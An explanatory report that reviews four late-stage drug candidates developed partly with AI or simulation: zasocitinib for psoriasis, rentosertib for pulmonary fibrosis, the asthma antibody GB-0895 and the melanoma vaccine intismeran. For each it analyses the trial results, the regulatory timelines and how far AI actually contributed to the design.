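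In Phase 2, Nimbus randomly assigned 259 patients to placebo or one of four daily doses for 12 weeks. The lowest dose, 2 mg, did not clearly beat placebo on PASI 75, according to *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis*. The 15 mg and 30 mg doses did about equally well, with 68% and 67% of patients reaching PASI 75. On 30 mg, 33% of patients had completely clear skin, according to *JAK-STAT pathway-associated skin diseases*. Takeda took the 30 mg dose into Phase 3.

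Takeda then ran two pivotal trials, the large studies that support most of an approval application, with 693 and 1,108 patients. Both compared zasocitinib with placebo and with apremilast (Otezla), an older psoriasis pill. The co-primary endpoints in each trial were the share of patients with clear or almost clear skin at week 16 and the share reaching PASI 75 at week 16. Zasocitinib met both endpoints in each trial, along with all 44 ranked secondary endpoints, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 study of oral zasocitinib in plaque psoriasis*.

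A third trial, LATITUDE Atlas, compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu in 606 patients. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which pill. In June 2026, Takeda announced that its drug had beaten Sotyktu, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. Takeda presented the numbers at a dermatology congress in Vienna on 30 September, and Campbell (2026) summarizes them in *EADV 2026*.

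| Trial | Result measured | Zasocitinib 30 mg | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, week 12 | PASI 75 | 67% | 6% (placebo) |
| Two pivotal Phase 3 trials, week 16 | Clear or almost clear skin | 69–71% | 11–13% (placebo); about 30% (apremilast) |
| LATITUDE Atlas, week 16 | PASI 100 (primary endpoint) | 36.5% | 13.9% (Sotyktu) |
| LATITUDE Atlas, week 16 | PASI 90 | 62.5% | 34.0% (Sotyktu) |
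| LATITUDE Atlas, week 16 | sPGA 0 | 43.2% | 18.5% (Sotyktu) |

These are large effects. In the pivotal trials, about 58 more patients in every 100 had clear or almost clear skin on zasocitinib than on placebo. Based on the comparison with Sotyktu, one more patient would have completely clear skin for every four or five treated with zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu. Complete clearance is a demanding endpoint, and Takeda chose it in advance.

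Patients also kept improving after week 16. About two-thirds reached PASI 90 by week 24, according to Dermatology Times' *Breaking Down Zasocitinib Data at AAD 2026* (2026). Melinda Gooderham, a dermatologist who reviewed the data there, said that a pill could now match a biologic (an injected antibody). But these trials did not compare zasocitinib with one, so her claim rests on comparing results from separate studies.

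The evidence on how long the benefit lasts is encouraging but weaker. Among patients who had responded by week 24, up to 93% still had a response at week 52 in the smaller pivotal trial and at week 40 in the larger one. That is the most favourable figure, and Takeda's researchers planned the analysis of the smaller trial only after the trial had begun producing data.

Zasocitinib's selectivity may explain part of its advantage over Sotyktu. Nimbus had long argued that a more selective molecule would be safe at higher doses, and the approved dose of Sotyktu is only 6 mg. At these doses, laboratory data and simulated blood levels suggest that zasocitinib blocks TYK2 more strongly and for more of the day. They also suggest that Sotyktu barely affects JAK1 and JAK3, inhibiting them by about 3% over a day, compared with 0% for zasocitinib. Since Sotyktu already spares these related enzymes fairly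 well, zasocitinib's million-fold selectivity probably helps patients mainly by allowing a strong dose.

### Safety

The most common side effects in Phase 3 were upper respiratory infections, inflammation of the nose and throat, and acne. Takeda reported no new safety concerns, and patients in the direct comparison tolerated zasocitinib about as well as Sotyktu.

However, about 3% of patients taking zasocitinib had a serious adverse event, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo, according to AJMC (2026). The drug did not necessarily cause these events, and the raw percentages can exaggerate the gap if patients spent longer on zasocitinib than on placebo. FDA reviewers will presumably consider what the events were and how long each group took its pills.

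Rare harms are harder to rule out. If 1,500 people in trials take a drug that causes a blood clot in one person in 2,000, there is nearly an even chance that none of them will get a clot from it. The concern is reasonable because zasocitinib is related to the older JAK drugs, but the FDA chose not to put those drugs' warnings on Sotyktu, which is a favourable precedent.

### The FDA's timetable

The FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review in September 2026. Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts it in mid-March. Patsnap's database entry *Zasocitinib*, updated on 12 November, listed the drug as under priority review, and AIAIAI.FYI's editors found the same status on 18 November. The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug.

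The FDA will probably approve zasocitinib. In Chancellor's data, 91.8% of programs that reached FDA review were approved, and zasocitinib has strong results from three Phase 3 trials. The agency could still delay its decision, ask for more data or require a safety warning.

Approval wouldn't guarantee commercial success. Sotyktu earned $291 million worldwide in 2025, far below Bristol's original hopes. Takeda expects zasocitinib's annual sales to peak at $3 billion to $6 billion. It is also testing the drug in psoriatic arthritis, Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis and other conditions, and some analysts' highest forecasts depend on approvals for those uses.

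### The dispute over the AI label

BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* and *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, the review that gives the binding figures, both call zasocitinib AI-designed without reservation. A speaker named Winkelman told Dermatology Times that the drug came from artificial intelligence and was "based on millions of data points". That description fits machine learning better than free energy perturbation, although scientists do use experimental data to tune the simulation's equations.

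Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, declined the phrase "first AI-approved drug" in September 2026 when speaking about a compound that Nimbus identified in 2020. His view carries weight because he co-wrote the discovery paper. He was also arguing against his company's interest, since Nimbus would gain prestige, and perhaps investors, from having discovered the first AI drug. He isn't hostile to the technology. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), he described computational chemistry combined with AI as "fully embedded in how we innovate".

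On the published evidence, zasocitinib does not meet the narrow definition of an AI-designed drug, in which a machine-learning system mainly generates or chooses the molecule. Its core came from a physics-based screen and resembled one that Bristol had published, and chemists developed it using simulations. It is an AI-derived candidate in the broad sense, because machine learning helped assess the compounds. Someone who counts any sophisticated prediction software as AI could reasonably call zasocitinib AI-designed, but would then have to apply the same standard to older drugs that chemists designed with computer models.

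### What an approval would prove

Approval would show that a molecule developed largely through simulation can pass every stage of testing. The trials already suggest that careful optimization can produce a better drug for a target that a competitor reached first, a finding more useful to chemists. Approval would not contradict Leiden's complaint that none of about 50 AI companies gave Vertex a viable drug, because he was talking about AI working alone.

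An approval would reveal little about AI's ability to find new targets, which Santoro thinks is its harder problem. Scientists already had good reason to believe that blocking TYK2 would help patients. Rentosertib, a lung-disease drug for which AI found both the target and the molecule, is a better test of that ability. One approval also could not show that AI raises the success rate, because more than nine in ten candidates fail and a single success may be luck.

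Approval would not show that AI has made drug development much faster, either. Nimbus started working on TYK2 in about 2013, so approval in March 2027 would come about 14 years later, near the top of the usual range of 10 to 15 years. Measured from 2016, when Schrödinger joined, it would have taken 11 years. The team needed about four of those years to identify the compound and spent most of the rest testing it in people.

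## Rentosertib: a target and a molecule both found with AI

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a drug developer listed in Hong Kong, used one AI system to pick the protein that the pill blocks and another to generate the molecule. Rentosertib is therefore a clearer case of an AI-designed drug than zasocitinib, but it is much further from approval. Its Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and should produce its main results in 2029.

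### The disease and how doctors measure it

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Cells called fibroblasts, which repair damage in a healthy lung, multiply, turn into a more active form and keep depositing collagen, so the lung stiffens. A signalling protein called TGF-β drives much of this change. The disease is most common in people over 60. Median survival without treatment is two to three years, according to Insilico's main paper on the discovery, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024).

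The FDA approved two drugs for IPF in 2014, nintedanib (Ofev) and pirfenidone (Esbriet). Both slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it. They also have side effects, but they will be hard to displace because they will soon get cheaper as their patents expire, according to Drug Discovery News. In October 2025, HCPLive (2025) reported that the FDA had approved nerandomilast (Jascayd), the first new IPF drug in more than ten years. An analyst cited by PharmaVoice called its potential impact "modest".

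Trials of these drugs rely on forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a patient can blow out after taking the deepest possible breath. FVC falls as scarring stiffens the lungs. The reading also depends on effort and technique, so it can vary between visits even if the disease hasn't changed. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 mL, according to the 2026 review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

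For comparison, patients on placebo in Jascayd's Phase 3 trial lost about 184 mL of FVC over a year, and those on the higher dose lost about 115 mL, a benefit of 69 mL.

### How the software arrived at TNIK

Insilico began with PandaOmics, its software for finding drug targets. The main input was 15 public datasets on gene activity in people with IPF, 11 from lung tissue and four from blood. PandaOmics applies several scoring methods to such data. One identifies genes that are more or less active in diseased tissue. Others use maps of how proteins interact, and give a gene a higher score if its neighbours are linked to the disease. Causal inference works backwards from changes in gene activity to the proteins that could have caused them. The software also analyses publications, grant applications and clinical trial records. Each method produces a ranked list of genes, and PandaOmics combines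 the lists.

Insilico's researchers then limited the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them. They also filtered for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could block the target. TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates.

The software therefore narrowed the search for a protein that drives IPF to little-studied proteins of a familiar type that a pill could probably block. This made commercial sense, because chemists know how to make kinase inhibitors and a new target has few competitors. But the filters could have excluded a better target.

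To validate the scoring, Insilico trained its models on data published before a cutoff date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies pursued later. The test shows whether the software can predict which targets companies will choose. It is weaker evidence that the software can find targets that work in patients, because most of the targets companies pursue fail.

### How new the link to fibrosis was

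Researchers had already studied TNIK as a cancer target because it helps to activate genes controlled by Wnt signalling, a growth pathway that is often overactive in cancer. TNIK also has a role in TGF-β signalling, according to *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a January 2026 review.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier research connecting TNIK to five pathways that drive fibrosis. In one of those studies, an older TNIK inhibitor called KY-05009 blocked a change that TGF-β causes in lung cancer cells, and a similar change contributes to scarring. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the trial's lead investigators has said that TNIK had never been linked to fibrosis before, which is too strong given this research.

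Ren and colleagues make the more careful claim that nobody had studied TNIK as a drug target in IPF. The software combined scattered evidence and put TNIK at the top of a list. A well-read biologist could have had the same idea, but it seems nobody had acted on it.

### How Insilico designed the molecule

Other scientists had published crystal structures of TNIK with two older inhibitors attached. Insilico's team used these structures to set up Chemistry42, its software for generating molecules, and made two important choices before the software proposed any molecules.

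The team first chose to have the drug bind in the pocket that normally holds ATP, the molecule from which a kinase takes its phosphate groups. Many kinase drugs bind there but, like the older JAK drugs, they often block related enzymes too. To address this, the team required each molecule not only to form a hydrogen bond at a particular point in the pocket, but also to have a water-repelling part that reached into the cavity behind the pocket, because that cavity varies more between kinases than the pocket does.

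Chemistry42 then ran 30 generative models in parallel. The software scored each proposed structure on how well it fitted the pocket and matched the two required features. It penalized molecules that would be hard to synthesize or had unsuitable properties, such as being too large. The models shared their structures and scores as they ran, so each could build on the others' best results.

Insilico selected compounds that looked new, practical to make and suitable as medicines, and chemists synthesized and tested them. The first rounds produced strong TNIK inhibitors that would have made poor drugs because liver enzymes broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that clear other medicines, and they barely dissolved. Another round of optimization fixed enough of these problems to produce rentosertib, then called INS018_055.

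The main text of the paper gives a total of about 18 months from target discovery to the choice of a candidate, but not the time each step took or the number of compounds that chemists made. It also doesn't separate the software's contribution to the final round from the chemists'. The generative models clearly supplied the starting structures, but it is harder to judge how much they helped turn those structures into a usable drug.

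| Step | Time taken or dates |
|---|---|
| Target discovery to choice of candidate | About 18 months |
| Start of project to first tests in people | About 30 months |
| Phase 1, New Zealand | February to September 2022 |
| Phase 2a, China | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| Phase 3, China | September 2026 to October 2029 (estimated main results) |

More than two years passed between the last patient finishing Phase 2a and the first patient starting Phase 3, longer than the 18 months that discovery took.

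### Evidence before the trials in patients

A contract laboratory tested rentosertib against 430 kinases. Insilico followed up on the 42 that the drug affected most and found that it inhibited TNIK most strongly, halving the enzyme's activity at 31 nanomolar. At higher concentrations, the drug also inhibited several other kinases involved in fibrosis, including TGFBR1, the receptor through which TGF-β acts.

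This overlap might help patients, but it would make a successful trial harder to interpret, because some of the benefit could come from blocking proteins that the software didn't choose. There is some evidence that TNIK itself matters. When researchers reduced TNIK in lung cancer cells without using the drug, gene activity changed in much the same way as it did with rentosertib.

In mice with chemically scarred lungs, the two higher doses of rentosertib reduced the scarred area by more than 75%, and the drug performed about as well as nintedanib. Insilico then ran a Phase 1 trial of rentosertib in 78 healthy volunteers in New Zealand and another Phase 1 trial in China. Side effects were mostly mild, and the drug reached similar levels in the blood in both countries.

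### The Phase 2a trial

Xu Zuojun, a lung specialist at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and colleagues published the Phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They had randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to placebo or one of three rentosertib regimens for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking. About half of the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, according to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's account of the trial.

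The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients who had at least one adverse event after starting treatment. FVC was a secondary measure.

| Group | Patients | At least one adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 (70.6%) |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 (72.2%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 (83.3%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 (83.3%) |

Insilico Medicine reported that the trial met this endpoint. The higher rates in the last two groups amount to two or three extra patients in each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists low potassium among the rarer side effects. No one in the 60 mg once-daily group had a serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the drug. Investigators will need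 to monitor liver problems in a longer trial, particularly because nintedanib can also cause them and some patients will take both drugs.

The FVC results attracted most of the attention. FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in patients on placebo (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6 mL). A confidence interval is the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data.

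Other measures gave weaker support. Blood levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making collagen, fell during treatment and tended to fall further in patients whose FVC improved. Patients in the 60 mg group reported less trouble with coughing, but the data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC.

### Why the trial cannot settle whether the drug works

The average gain on rentosertib exceeded the 80 mL that matters to patients, but the relevant comparison is with placebo. The difference between the two groups was 118.7 mL. Its margin of error can be estimated by combining the margins for each group, which are 87.5 mL and about 95.9 mL:

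√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about −11 mL to +249 mL. Within that range, rentosertib could be by far the best IPF drug ever tested, or it could do nothing or slightly worsen the disease. The range is a rough estimate, but a more exact method would not narrow it much.

Individual patients also had a large influence on the group averages. For one patient on placebo and another on 30 mg once a day, FVC readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, so their true starting points are uncertain. In a group of 17, an error of 600 mL in one patient shifts the average by about 35 mL.

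When Insilico first released figures in 2024, it gave the placebo group's decline as 62.3 mL, three times the published 20.3 mL. Leaving out one placebo patient with an apparent gain of about 650 mL would account for the whole difference. To Insilico's credit, the published figure makes the drug look less effective, but the change shows how little data the comparison rests on.

The headline result also comes from the best of three rentosertib groups. Xu described a "dose-dependent efficacy trend", which would be a good sign because real drug effects often grow with the dose. However, the group taking 60 mg once a day did better than the group taking 30 mg twice a day, according to the trade publication GEN, although both took the same daily total. The higher peak level in the blood may explain the difference, or it may be luck, and groups of 18 are too small to show which.

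Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. At the rate seen in Jascayd's trial, a patient on placebo would lose about 42 mL in that time, which is easy to miss when readings vary so much. A short trial also can't show whether an early gain lasts. Rentosertib reduces inflammation as well as scarring, at least in animals, so some of the early improvement might come from reduced swelling in the lungs rather than reversed scarring.

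Some patients may also have missed their final measurement. Insilico ran an extra analysis that filled in missing readings with plausible values, assuming that patients with missing data were otherwise similar to the rest. That assumption would fail if, for example, patients dropped out because they were getting worse.

Another small IPF trial produced a similar pattern with a different drug. Endeavor gave 41 patients ENV-101 or placebo for 12 weeks, according to Fierce Biotech's *Taking on pharma giants, Endeavor links IPF drug to improved lung function*. FVC, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person, rose by 1.9% on the drug and fell by 1.3% on placebo. Promising early results have often misled researchers in this field, though both drugs may work. Toby Maher, a lung specialist whom Insilico quotes in praise of its approach, noted "multiple late phase trial failures in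 the last decade" in IPF.

The Phase 2a results were good enough to justify a larger trial. But Insilico went straight to Phase 3 after a 12-week trial in which 18 patients received the chosen dose. In Chancellor's data, 55% of programs that enter Phase 3 pass it. Rentosertib's chances are probably lower, because most drugs reach Phase 3 with more evidence.

### The Phase 3 trial

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial on 7 July and reported on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company called it the world's first Phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. The claim to be first depends on the word "generative", because zasocitinib had already finished Phase 3.

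Xu is leading the trial, which will compare once-daily rentosertib with placebo for 52 weeks in about 320 patients, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. All 47 centres are in China. Neither patients nor doctors will know who is taking the drug.

The longer treatment and larger groups fix the main weaknesses of Phase 2a, but the trial may still be too small to detect a modest benefit. If half of the patients take rentosertib and patients' FVC varies as much over the year as it did in Jascayd's trial, the trial would have about a 97% chance of detecting a benefit of 119 mL, as Phase 2a suggested. The chance falls to about 60% if the benefit is 69 mL, like Jascayd's. A failed trial could therefore mean either that rentosertib doesn't work or that it works about as well as Jascayd, the newest approved drug, and the trial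 missed the benefit by chance.

The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. One lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Three years looks too optimistic, because that would be September 2029, a month before the results are due. Approval in China is unlikely before 2030.

### What the FDA might want from a trial run only in China

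The FDA can approve a drug based entirely on foreign trials if the results apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators are competent, and the agency can check the data, by inspecting the trial sites if necessary.

The requirement about patients and medical practice will probably be the hardest for Insilico to meet. In 2022, the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug from Innovent and Eli Lilly, after a trial conducted only in China, and recommended a trial in several countries. One problem was that the trial had compared sintilimab with chemotherapy that was no longer the best treatment available in the United States.

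The FDA may want to know whether rentosertib adds anything to existing IPF drugs, since a US patient may already be taking nintedanib, pirfenidone or Jascayd. The phase 2a trial included patients on nintedanib or pirfenidone, but in groups too small to give a clear answer. It ended more than a year before Jascayd was approved.

The FDA may also ask whether Chinese and American patients respond to the drug in the same way. The similar blood levels in New Zealand and China are reassuring, and Insilico argues that its Phase 2a patients resembled those in a large British study of IPF. But Xu and colleagues ended their paper by calling for longer trials in a more varied group of patients "from around the globe". The Phase 3 trial is longer and larger, but it does not enroll patients worldwide.

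Insilico's second Phase 2a trial, in the United States, was enrolling patients in mid-2025. The company plans to enroll 60 adults, treat them for up to 12 weeks and test doses similar to those in the Chinese trial. The trial could help show that the dose suits American patients and is reasonably safe for them. Like the Chinese trial, it is too small to confirm that the drug works.

The FDA gave rentosertib orphan drug status in February 2023, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an article from Xu's hospital, PUMCH. This status gives developers of drugs for rare diseases tax credits and a period without direct competition, but they must still show that the drug works.

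A strong result in China might persuade the FDA to accept one Phase 3 trial with supporting evidence, as US law allows. More likely, the agency would ask for another year-long trial with a substantial number of American patients. If Insilico waited for the Chinese results before starting the second trial, and it took as long as the current one, its results would not be available until late 2032.

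## GB-0895 and intismeran: late-stage products in which AI did part of the design

Zasocitinib and rentosertib are pills, but AI also helped design two injected products that have reached Phase 3. Only some counts of AI drugs include them. GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines, a US company that designs proteins with machine learning. Intismeran autogene is a cancer vaccine that Moderna and Merck make separately for each patient, using an algorithm to choose its contents.

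### A known target for severe asthma

When pollen, smoke or a virus irritates the cells lining the airways, they release thymic stromal lymphopoietin (TSLP), a signalling protein that activates several kinds of immune cell. Those cells release further signals, including interleukins 4, 5 and 13, which cause swelling, mucus and an influx of eosinophils, white blood cells that can damage the airway. Most older asthma antibodies block one of these later signals, while blocking TSLP acts earlier and weakens several of them.

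The FDA approved the first antibody against TSLP, Tezspire (tezepelumab), in December 2021. In its main Phase 3 trial, patients on Tezspire had an average of 0.93 serious asthma attacks a year, compared with 2.10 on placebo. Tezspire is injected every four weeks.

Generate therefore needed an antibody that patients would prefer to Tezspire, but it didn't need AI to find a target. GB-0895's main selling point is that it is injected every six months.

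### What "optimized using AI" means

Generate describes GB-0895 as "optimized using AI", according to AIAIAI.FYI. The aim was an antibody that binds TSLP very tightly, binds little else and lasts longer in the blood. The word "optimized" suggests that scientists began with an antibody that already bound TSLP and used software to improve it.

An antibody is a Y-shaped protein, and six loops at the tip of each arm make most of the contact with its target. Together the loops contain roughly 60 positions, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids. Changing five of the 60 gives more than 13 trillion possible antibodies, far too many to make and test one by one.

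Companies that design antibodies with machine learning usually work in cycles. They train a model on many protein sequences and structures so that it learns which amino acids tend to occur together in proteins that fold properly. The model takes the starting antibody and the shape of its target, estimates which amino acids are likely to work at each position, and proposes variants with several changes at once. Scientists make a small share of these variants, measure how tightly they bind and how stable they are, and use the measurements to improve the next round.

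The method is most useful for combinations, because two changes that each help a little may clash. Scientists can also get a tight binder without AI, using an older laboratory method in which they generate billions of random variants and select the ones that stay bound longest.

The half-life, the time it takes for the amount of drug in the blood to fall by half, depends largely on the stem of the Y. Cells constantly take in antibodies from the blood. A receptor called FcRn binds to the stem and returns the antibody to the blood before the cell can destroy it, and changing a few amino acids in the stem can strengthen that binding. Scientists found one widely used set of three changes, known as YTE, about two decades ago without AI. GSK used YTE in depemokimab (Exdensur), a twice-yearly asthma antibody against interleukin-5 that the FDA approved in December 2025. A six-month schedule therefore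 isn't evidence that AI was necessary.

The share of a dose that remains in the body after t days is roughly 2<sup>−t/h</sup>, where h is the half-life in days. Tezspire's half-life is about 26 days, so nearly half of a dose is left when the next one is due, but less than 1% would be left after six months. With a half-life of 90 days, about a quarter would be left after six months.

Tighter binding makes that remainder go further. When there is much more antibody than TSLP, the share of TSLP that the antibody occupies is

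C / (C + K<sub>d</sub>)

where C is the concentration of antibody and K<sub>d</sub> is the dissociation constant, which is smaller for tighter binding. If C starts at ten times K<sub>d</sub>, the antibody occupies 91% of the TSLP. When C falls to a quarter of that level, the share drops to 71%. An antibody that binds ten times more tightly would still occupy 96% at the lower level. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why Generate wanted to improve both properties.

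### The trials of GB-0895

In Phase 1, Generate gave people with mild to moderate asthma a single dose of GB-0895 and estimated its half-life at roughly three months. Two signs of airway inflammation, eosinophils in the blood and nitric oxide in the breath, stayed lower for months afterwards. These results support the six-month dosing schedule, but they don't show that GB-0895 prevents asthma attacks, which the Phase 3 trials have to establish.

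Generate plans to enrol 786 people in each of two Phase 3 trials, SOLAIRIA-1 and SOLAIRIA-2. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI lists full enrolment for the first half of 2028 and main results for late 2028 to early 2029. Those dates look tight. Asthma attacks are infrequent and vary with the seasons, so trials usually follow each patient for a year. Someone who joined in spring 2028 would therefore finish in spring 2029. The FDA is unlikely to decide before 2030, given the time needed for an application and a standard review.

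Respiratory drugs have poor odds, but GB-0895 should do much better than most because it has already reached Phase 3 and blocking TSLP with Tezspire has prevented attacks. The main risk specific to GB-0895 is that its protection could fade before the next injection. Any side effect could also last for months, because doctors cannot easily remove a long-acting antibody from the body.

GB-0895 is an AI-derived candidate. Whether it is AI-designed in the narrow sense depends on how much the model changed the original antibody. If it succeeds, that would be good evidence that AI can help improve an antibody, though Exdensur, which was developed with older methods, sets a high standard. Success would not be evidence about AI's ability to choose targets.

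### How Moderna makes a vaccine for one patient

Intismeran is a vaccine that treats people who already have cancer. Patients in its melanoma trials had undergone surgery that removed all visible tumour, but a few cancer cells can survive and grow back. The vaccine trains the immune system to find them.

It does this using neoantigens, protein fragments found only in the tumour because a mutation has altered them. T cells, the immune cells that kill infected or cancerous cells, can recognize a neoantigen as foreign. Two people with melanoma rarely share many neoantigens, so each needs a different vaccine. *Individualized mRNA Vaccines in Melanoma*, a 2025 review, argues that such a treatment would be impossible without fast DNA sequencing and computer science.

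The process has six main steps:

1. Clinic staff take a sample of the tumour and some blood, as Moderna's *Exploring One Medicine for One Patient* explains.
2. A laboratory sequences both. The healthy blood cells show the DNA that the patient was born with, so differences in the tumour sample reveal the cancer's mutations.
3. Software works out which mutations alter a protein and what the altered fragments look like.
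4. An algorithm that Moderna developed with Merck predicts which fragments are most likely to provoke an immune response, and selects up to 34.
5. Moderna writes the code for all of them into a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA), encloses it in a fatty particle and sends it back to the clinic, according to an account in Drug Discovery and Development.
6. After the injection, the patient's own cells read the mRNA and make the fragments. T cells that recognize them multiply and can then attack tumour cells that carry the same fragments.

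Patients also receive Keytruda (pembrolizumab), Merck's antibody against PD-1, a protein that restrains T cells. The vaccine is meant to increase the number of T cells that can recognize the tumour, and Keytruda keeps the tumour from switching them off.

Moderna also uses AI in production. The company says an algorithm schedules each patient's batch, taking into account the factory's current capacity. Scheduling matters because every patient needs a separate batch by a particular date, but it doesn't affect what the vaccine contains.

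### What the algorithm has to predict

T cells can detect what is inside a tumour cell only through protein fragments that the cell displays on its surface, held by HLA molecules. A person has up to six main types of HLA molecule that display fragments to killer T cells, and each type can hold only certain fragments. A mutation is useless for the vaccine if none of the patient's HLA molecules can display it.

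A typical fragment is nine amino acids long. If a mutation changes one amino acid, the change can fall at any of the nine positions, which gives nine possible fragments. With six HLA types, that one mutation gives 54 pairs of fragment and HLA type to assess. A tumour with 300 such mutations would have 16,200 pairs, before counting fragments of other lengths.

Machine learning suits this problem because laboratories have measured how well many fragments bind to HLA molecules. NetMHCpan, a publicly available program from 2007, already used neural networks to predict binding for fragments that nobody had tested. Moderna's algorithm is proprietary, but any such program has to solve much the same problem. Knowing whether the mutated gene is active in the tumour also helps, since a cell can't display fragments of a protein it doesn't make.

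Predicting whether a T cell will respond is harder than predicting binding, and many fragments that bind well provoke no response. The vaccine includes up to 34 neoantigens, so it can work even if the algorithm is only moderately accurate. If only one prediction in five were right, a full vaccine would still contain about seven useful neoantigens.

A Phase 1 trial in 16 patients, 12 with melanoma and four with lung cancer, showed that at least some of the choices were good. Mass General (2024) reported that the vaccine strengthened existing immune responses and produced new, long-lasting ones.

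Kyle Holen, Moderna's head of development for therapeutics and oncology, said in BioSpace's *AI Enables Individualized Cancer Vaccines* that the algorithm could learn from data on patients' immune responses and clinical results. This would be an advantage over an ordinary drug, whose formula stays fixed. It would also create a problem for regulators, because later patients would receive vaccines designed by a different version of the algorithm than the trials tested.

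### The earlier melanoma trial

Merck and Moderna first compared the combination with Keytruda alone in KEYNOTE-942, a Phase 2b trial that enrolled 157 patients in Australia and the United States from 2019 to 2021. After about five years, the combination had reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 49%, according to The ASCO Post, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 71%.

An estimated 92.2% of patients on the combination were alive at five years, compared with 71.3% on Keytruda alone. The results were a good reason to run a larger trial, but only seven patients had died in each group, as epocrates reported, and the confidence interval included worse survival with the vaccine. Patients and doctors also knew who was receiving the vaccine.

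### The Phase 3 result

INTerpath-001 randomly assigned 1,137 patients with stage IIB to IV melanoma, two to one, to intismeran plus Keytruda or placebo plus Keytruda. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the vaccine. Patients could receive up to nine doses of the vaccine, one every three weeks, and Keytruda for about a year, according to Consultant360. Keytruda alone was a fair comparison because, according to BioPharm International, the FDA had already approved it for use after surgery in stage IIB, IIC and III melanoma.

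The primary endpoint was recurrence-free survival, the time until the cancer returned anywhere in the body or the patient died of any cause. A key secondary endpoint, distant metastasis-free survival, counted only death or spread to distant parts of the body.

Merck and Moderna announced in August 2026 that the trial had met both endpoints. They released the numbers on 22 October, after a median follow-up of 24.6 months. The table gives the results reported in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026).

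| Measure | Intismeran plus Keytruda | Placebo plus Keytruda | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% | 0.58 (0.45–0.75) |
| Alive without distant spread at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% | 0.62 (0.45–0.85) |
| Grade 3 to 5 (severe to fatal) treatment-related side effects | 14.2% | 13.4% | Not applicable |

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events happen in two groups. The ratio of 0.58 means that, over the whole follow-up, patients on intismeran had recurrences or died at 58% of the rate in the placebo group, hence the headline figure of a 42% reduction. At two years, the share of patients alive and free of recurrence was 12.2 percentage points higher in the vaccine group, or about one more patient for every eight vaccinated. Almost 18% of the vaccine group had relapsed or died by then.

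In the first six months, the groups did about equally well, with a hazard ratio for recurrence or death of 0.99. After that, the ratio was 0.42. Merck (2026) emphasizes the later figure, which comes from an analysis the companies had planned in advance. A delayed benefit makes biological sense, because nine doses at three-week intervals take about six months and some patients may already have had growing tumours when they started. But the overall figure of 42% is a better guide for a patient deciding whether to begin treatment, because nobody can predict who will get through the first six months without a recurrence.

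Another analysis excluded people who never received a dose of intismeran or placebo as planned, and found the reduction was 49%. This may be closer to the vaccine's effect once a patient gets it. But some patients will relapse while they wait for Moderna to make their vaccine, so the lower figure is again more realistic.

The result is strong because the trial was more than seven times as large as KEYNOTE-942 and the confidence interval excludes any reduction smaller than 25%. Some patients on the combination may have guessed their treatment despite the blinding, since 52.2% of that group had a fever and 51.0% had pain at the injection site. Such guesses are unlikely to explain much of the effect, because a returning melanoma is easier to verify than a symptom such as pain.

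The trial met its goal at an early, planned check of the data (Gardner, 2026, *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*). Results from early checks tend to exaggerate a drug's effect somewhat, so the final benefit may be smaller. The companies also reported a favourable trend in overall survival, but too few patients had died for a reliable comparison, so it is too early to know whether intismeran helps people live longer.

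Investors were still disappointed, and Moderna's shares fell 21% after the release. Many had expected Phase 3 to match the 49% reduction in the earlier trial, according to Steinzor. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought the vaccine was likely to win approval but questioned its value compared with giving immunotherapy before surgery, which may work about as well and cost less. INTerpath-001 can't compare the two approaches, because all its patients had surgery first.

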